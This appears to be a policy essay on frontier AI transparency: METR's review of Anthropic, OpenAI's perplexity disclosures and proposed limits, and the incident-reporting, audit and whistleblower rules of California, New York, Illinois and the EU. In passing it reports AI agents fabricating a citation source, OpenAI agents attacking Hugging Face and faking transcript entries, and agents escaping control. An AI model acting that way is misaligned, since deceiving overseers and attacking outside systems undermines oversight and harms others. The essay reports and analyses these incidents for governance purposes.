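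Two further points affect how much credit the pledges deserve. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company had started this work with METR earlier in the year and that it was separate from the embedded assessors Amodei promised in September. The main finding also alarmed people who worry about losing control of AI, but investors may well have liked it, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat a finding that could hurt both its safety record and its share price.

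METR depends on developers in some respects. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for assessments, but the companies give it free use of their models and decide whether to invite it back.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November OpenAI published a measure of its progress that it had previously kept internal. The figures concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text by predicting each token from the ones before it. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its log-perplexity is

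L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and its perplexity is e^L. Suppose a text has two tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. Then L is about 1.04 and the perplexity about 2.8, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower number means better prediction.

In the post, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, connected several values of L with the abilities that appeared around them. The third column assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula:

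| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities, in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Transformative results in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model used on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results |
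| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki argued that developers need a measure that will still work when AI does much of the research. Tests of particular skills go out of date quickly. He thought AI might produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one OpenAI had just seen in mathematics, and he doubted that research on alignment and monitoring would keep pace. He admitted that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it.

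Pachocki also proposed common limits. Developers would agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity, or past some limit on other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. They would then agree on the next limit. He didn't suggest a first value or a date, as PYMNTS pointed out. OpenAI also hadn't specified the limit on lost monitorability in Astra's system card, so it has proposed a kind of rule for the industry without saying where developers should stop.

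The post concedes four weaknesses in the metric. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including chain of thought. Finally, perplexity has an unknown minimum because some text is inherently unpredictable, and near that minimum a tiny fall in perplexity could accompany a large gain in ability.

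Of the four problems, the most serious for anyone who wants to set a limit is that perplexity doesn't account for later training. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same, despite almost three years of rapid progress between them. A developer could stay above an agreed perplexity and still make its models far more capable by other means. Pachocki allowed for this by mentioning other measurements, but he did not specify them. OpenAI's test data came from its own internal code, which is convenient for tracking one company but not for comparing several. The researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement.

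Comparisons between models also depend on how each developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, and the second looks worse. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes gives both a score of 0.2. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested a measure of this kind for future comparisons.

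OpenAI made another unforced disclosure that autumn besides Perplexity. In September it published six cases in which its models had behaved in worrying ways during testing or training, under a new system meant to release such reports faster. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes one that few outsiders could have discovered, in which an agent that couldn't supply a web citation for its answer uploaded the answer to the internet and cited that.

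### Whether rivals answered

Microsoft responded within days. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies' models divide text into tokens the same way, so the scores are directly comparable. Suleyman promised to keep sharing such results.

This is what the theory of unravelling predicts for a company with a respectable score, but it is only a small start. Microsoft is OpenAI's partner as well as its competitor, and it already had access to OpenAI's test data, which Suleyman called a special case. It also had an obvious interest in showing that its model belonged near the frontier.

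Anthropic had not published comparable figures when Mowshowitz wrote, but he noted a possible legal reason. The company had just gone public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. Publishing an important number missing from its prospectus might also have invited lawsuits. Outsiders can infer little from its silence before that date. The legal explanation will be weaker after that, though fear of lawsuits could outlast the quiet period.

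Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, suspected that the unredacted METR report contained similar figures for Anthropic's models, though he had no inside information. He argued that OpenAI's decision to publish showed that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive. This goes too far, because OpenAI said the disclosure had a drawback, which it accepted, and the drawback could be greater for a company whose rivals would learn more from its figures. But Anthropic can no longer claim that no developer could reasonably publish such figures.

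### Whether standards need public evidence

In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying developers' safety claims was premature. Most of the claims were too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody had settled methods for measuring the danger that an AI system might escape human control. She wanted outside investigators to behave more like scientists, coming up with hypotheses, testing them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She gave three reasons:

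- Developers need to learn one another's methods in enough detail to try them. Private exchanges between competitors are difficult both socially and legally, so they mostly learn from what others publish.
- Scientists outside the companies can take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else but have much less to gain from speed.
- Other experts can judge the investigators. A company would find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient one.

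A norm like this would benefit the work of her employer, METR, but the last of these reasons is inconvenient for METR because the norm would expose its own mistakes.

McCandlish gave the main objection to fuller disclosure when he defended the cuts to METR's November report. "We redacted a lot", he wrote in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an explanation of exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR had described.

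This objection is strong for methods that make models more capable. If METR had published a list of the techniques that doubled Anthropic's pace, every competitor would have tried them within weeks, including developers that spend little on safety. Cotra's argument doesn't require such a list. She accepts redactions to protect intellectual property, and her July essay conceded that complete openness would wipe out enormously valuable secrets and much of America's lead over China.

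The objection is weaker for evidence about how well safeguards work. A rival that learned how Anthropic tests its monitors would mostly get better at testing its own. A developer may still need to fix a flaw before describing it. A measure of overall progress falls between these cases, because it may convince rivals that they are behind without showing them how to catch up. Anthropic had already let METR publish the finding most likely to convince them, which was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

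Theft is also a reason for caution about private judgement, because an assessor that holds a developer's secrets is one more organisation for thieves to attack. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and, in a later incident, probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Assessors can reduce this risk by working only on the developer's machines, as the METR and Redwood researchers did at OpenAI in the summer. But then they can't easily show the evidence to anyone who might correct their interpretation.

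A trusted assessor can still correct what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations without showing its evidence. Mowshowitz was surprised by how many people revised their views after METR's November report. Ryan Greenblatt, then one of the best-informed outsiders, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. A rival that wants to know whether Anthropic reviews its training code might likewise accept METR's word.

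METR's verdict alone is not enough to base a technical standard on. To decide how fast is too fast, or which monitor is good enough, developers would need to know how METR measured speed and monitor quality, and whether its method works on their own models. When even METR's and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret the data, a verdict without further detail gives everyone else very little to build on. Anthropic could let a second assessor, chosen by somebody else, examine the redacted material and publish whether it agreed. The material would stay hidden from competitors, and readers would no longer have to trust METR alone.

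## What legal duties make developers say

An assessor sees only what a developer has agreed to show. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to disclose some information regardless. But much of the most revealing material goes only to officials, while the public mainly gets policies and summaries.

### Who has to disclose what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat much of its wording. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. Both laws take effect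 on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

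The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that computing power. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR published for developers' staff, says the EU has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
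|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published; covers ten topics | Published; covers the same topics "in detail" | Published from 2028; same topics | Sent to the EU's AI Office; public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Incident reports | To the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
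| Internal deployment | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | As in California | As in California | Partly covered; no public report specified |
| Audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028; redacted report published | Outside evaluation of new models, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle major risks | No section on it | Much as in California | Signatories promise not to retaliate; EU directive protects staff on EU contracts |
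| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and much less for the market leaders. The state penalties for breaking these rules therefore matter more as an official finding that a company broke its commitments than as a financial cost.

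### The duty to publish a policy

The California Legislature said in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that some disclosed too little. The law turned this existing norm into a duty. METR had counted 12 frameworks the month before the law took effect, so the law probably did more to make existing documents binding than to produce new ones.

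California lists ten topics that a developer has to address. The developer must explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous, but it can choose its own threshold. Still, a common list makes omissions easier to notice. One topic is the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the systems that oversee it. Another is how the developer takes account of "industry-consensus best practices", which even a company that ignores what its rivals do now has to address.

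The law also makes it harder for a large developer to weaken its framework without rivals and critics knowing. The developer may still do so, but it must publish any materially changed version and a justification within 30 days.

California's SB 53 also gives system cards a firmer legal basis. Before or when it releases a frontier model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If xAI today released a model above the law's computing-power threshold and again published no system card, as with Grok 4 in 2025, California could seek a penalty. OpenAI justified releasing GPT-4.1 without a card by saying it was not a frontier model, but SB 53 defines that term by computing power, so a developer's own label doesn't decide whether the duty applies.

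The law still has two gaps. The first is that developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model is covered. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and it must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. The second gap is an exemption for models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation. A company that calls a release experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, could try to use this exemption, though the argument would be weak for a model that anyone could use.

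SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a model only if they make it available to a third party. The law would not have required Anthropic to publish anything about the three unreleased models that METR described in November, beyond a general account of how it manages the risks of internal use.

SB 53 also requires developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require any involvement, so a developer can comply by reporting none. In July 2026, six months after the law took effect, OpenAI was still the only one of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index to disclose how its external tests related to internal deployment. This gives some idea of the law's effect, but that effect is hard to isolate because the EU's Code began to apply only five months before SB 53 did, and public criticism was pushing some of the same companies in the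 same direction.

### When breaking a promise becomes illegal

California forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also be truthful about whether it follows its framework, and failing to follow the framework is a separate violation. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. New York and Illinois use nearly the same words.

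Models of unravelling assume that firms may stay silent but cannot lie, and these rules partly make that true. They apply to any statement on the subject, not just formal documents. If a developer falsely told journalists that humans reviewed every change its models made to training code, it could be liable if that review was part of how it managed catastrophic risk. Rivals therefore have somewhat more reason to believe such a statement than they did in 2025. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and would first need evidence of what happened inside the company.

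The same liability can make statements vaguer. Suppose a developer is considering a promise that a human will review *every* change to its training code. Its lawyers estimate a 30 per cent chance that staff will miss some changes and a 50 per cent chance that the state could then prove it. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million "per violation" but does not specify how to count violations. If all the missed changes count as one violation, the expected penalty at the cap is 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $150,000. If 100 missed changes count as 100 violations, it is $15 million. A promise of "appropriate human review" is very hard to break, but rivals learn almost nothing from it.

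In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group said that this triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't tell judges to read a framework that way. Until a court does so, a developer has a reason to leave such requirements unclear.

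New York's version may help because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. A framework full of vague words like "appropriate" might then violate the publication duty itself. The effect will depend on how strictly the state's new office interprets "in detail".

Developers can also limit their legal risk by separating the documents they must follow from those they choose to follow. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it changed the voluntary policy to drop its promise to pause. The ban on misleading statements probably covers both documents, but the duty to comply is clearer for the compliance framework. Readers who want to know what a developer has promised may now have to compare two documents and work out which one a court would enforce.

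### What regulators learn and rivals don't

The legally required reports that come closest to describing developers' practice are confidential. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them. Both the summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The legislature said this was because releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

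This makes sense for a report that describes an unfixed weakness, but developers can't use the reports to correct their beliefs about one another. If all five developers in the earlier example told the state that staff reviewed every training change, each could still believe it was the only one doing so.

Aggregate figures could help a little. From January 2027 the office must give the legislature a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Suppose five developers report a total of 12 incidents to California. A developer that reported two knows that the other four averaged 2.5 each, so it can see that it isn't unusually honest or accident-prone. A total of zero would be much harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing happened or that nobody thought an event met the definition.

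That definition is narrow. In Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the outlet Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. The text shows why. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
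- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

The July attack injured nobody. The last item comes closest to applying, because some of the agents faked entries in their transcripts during a cyber test that was not designed to make them deceive anyone. But the developer is the first to judge whether an incident materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could have argued that these small trials did not.

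New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have changed the result. But those deadlines can start earlier. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident, while the 72 hours in the other two states can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This would make it harder for a company to delay reporting by waiting for senior managers to reach a conclusion. OpenAI's leaders had not reached one when its responders saw the early warning signs in June.

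The EU's Code seems to fit such cases better. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports also go to the AI Office, not the public.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company had opposed the law before its models attacked Hugging Face. Once the attack was public, OpenAI had little to lose from a rule that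 would impose similar scrutiny on its rivals. The request is still useful as a stated position on one kind of incident developers should look for. In the passages Engadget quoted, though, OpenAI asks for monitoring and security but doesn't ask that developers tell the public what they find.

### Signing, refusing and compelled answers

Each developer's choice whether to sign the Code was public. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed its chapter on safety and security, and Meta as one that refused. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the AI Act required.

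A public refusal is more informative than silence. When Meta refused to sign the Code, outsiders learned that it had considered the Code and objected to it, and they could judge its reasons, though they still did not know whether its safeguards were worse than those of the companies that signed. The reason for signing can also be unclear, since a company may already follow the Code or may want to avoid closer attention from regulators.

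A developer that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the AI Act and has to show its compliance in another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's one by one. The European Commission warns in its guidelines that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. The prospect of these extra requests is a clever incentive to sign.

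Developers that answered METR's questionnaire in May could redact anything they liked before METR published its report, and METR could not punish misleading answers. The Commission can compel answers and fine a company that gives incorrect or incomplete information. It can also ask a follow-up question when an answer relies on a loose term such as "neuralese". But the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the public will often learn only what the Commission decides to do about the answers.

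An investigation can also make information public when it leads to a lawsuit. The public learned from a lawsuit by California's attorney general that OpenAI had reportedly lost control of agents more than 80 times. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish such a total.

### Audits and protected staff

Illinois will be the first American state to require audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's framework and transparency rules. Those rules require a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to compare the developer's practice with its stated position. None of the four assessors that OpenAI appointed in November 2026 has that task.

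The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits.

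The state doesn't automatically see more than the public does. Under the Illinois legislation, the attorney general and the emergency management agency also receive a report that the developer has redacted. Officials who suspect that the developer has cut too much would have to use other powers to find out. Good auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects that ordinary auditors will often lack AI safety expertise, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

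New York's bill originally included a similar duty for large developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed it before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law lets the state's new office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. This could be more valuable than any of the current requirements, because regulators can respond to a new technique or a new kind of accident without waiting for another law.

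Whistleblower law makes it safer for insiders to report dangers than to go to the press, but its protection is narrow. In California, a developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The danger need not involve anything illegal, which addresses one of the main complaints in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

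The protection for reporting dangers that break no law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming might not qualify. But according to Kodama and Chen, every employee based in California is protected when reporting a suspected violation of SB 53 to the authorities or a suitable colleague. Violations could include a false public statement or a breach of the company's own framework, so a more precise framework gives more employees something they can safely report.

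These provisions protect disclosures only to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, not to journalists or outside assessors. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company had objected partly to their contact with METR and other safety organisations. The provisions would probably not have protected those conversations, even if everything the researchers said was true.

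Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and report to directors every quarter. This could help directors who each wrongly believe they are the only one worried. New York's act has no equivalent section. Signatories of the EU's Code promise not to retaliate against staff who take information about serious risks to the authorities.

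### The federal bill Anthropic promoted

A new federal law could replace much of this. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report of 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had quietly shown members of Congress a draft bill. Critics objected that the bill would stop states from requiring safety plans and incident reports.

Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents, and introduce federal versions of many of the same duties, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents to the Department of Commerce. Registered evaluators would review each developer periodically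 and tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger.

According to CNA, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and about as large as what SB 53 counts as a catastrophe: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Even then, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could act.

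In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of trading away important state laws for some transparency and little enforcement. He quoted Ketan Ramakrishnan, who called the bill "astonishingly bad", and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker in key respects than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in the House that summer. Bullock mainly objected that the bill gave regulators almost no power to write new rules and limited their power to shut down a model in an emergency. He thought its provisions on auditors' access to information were better.

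Anthropic told Reuters that the bill reflected the Advanced AI Framework it had published in June. The company said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and require developers to test their models, publish findings and accept independent evaluation. It had also written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." That is broadly consistent with its position when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the company said it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted.

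There is also a reasonable argument for involving a judge. Bullock noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse broad emergency powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

This argument doesn't justify the limits on rule-making nearly as well. Congress could require a judge's approval to shut down a model and still let a regulator ask developers new questions. Without that power, a federal list of disclosures could omit the subject of the next dispute, as SB 53 omitted attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and the states could no longer require the missing information.

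After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite one section, but Wiblin said the company had kept the feature he considered most dangerous. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.
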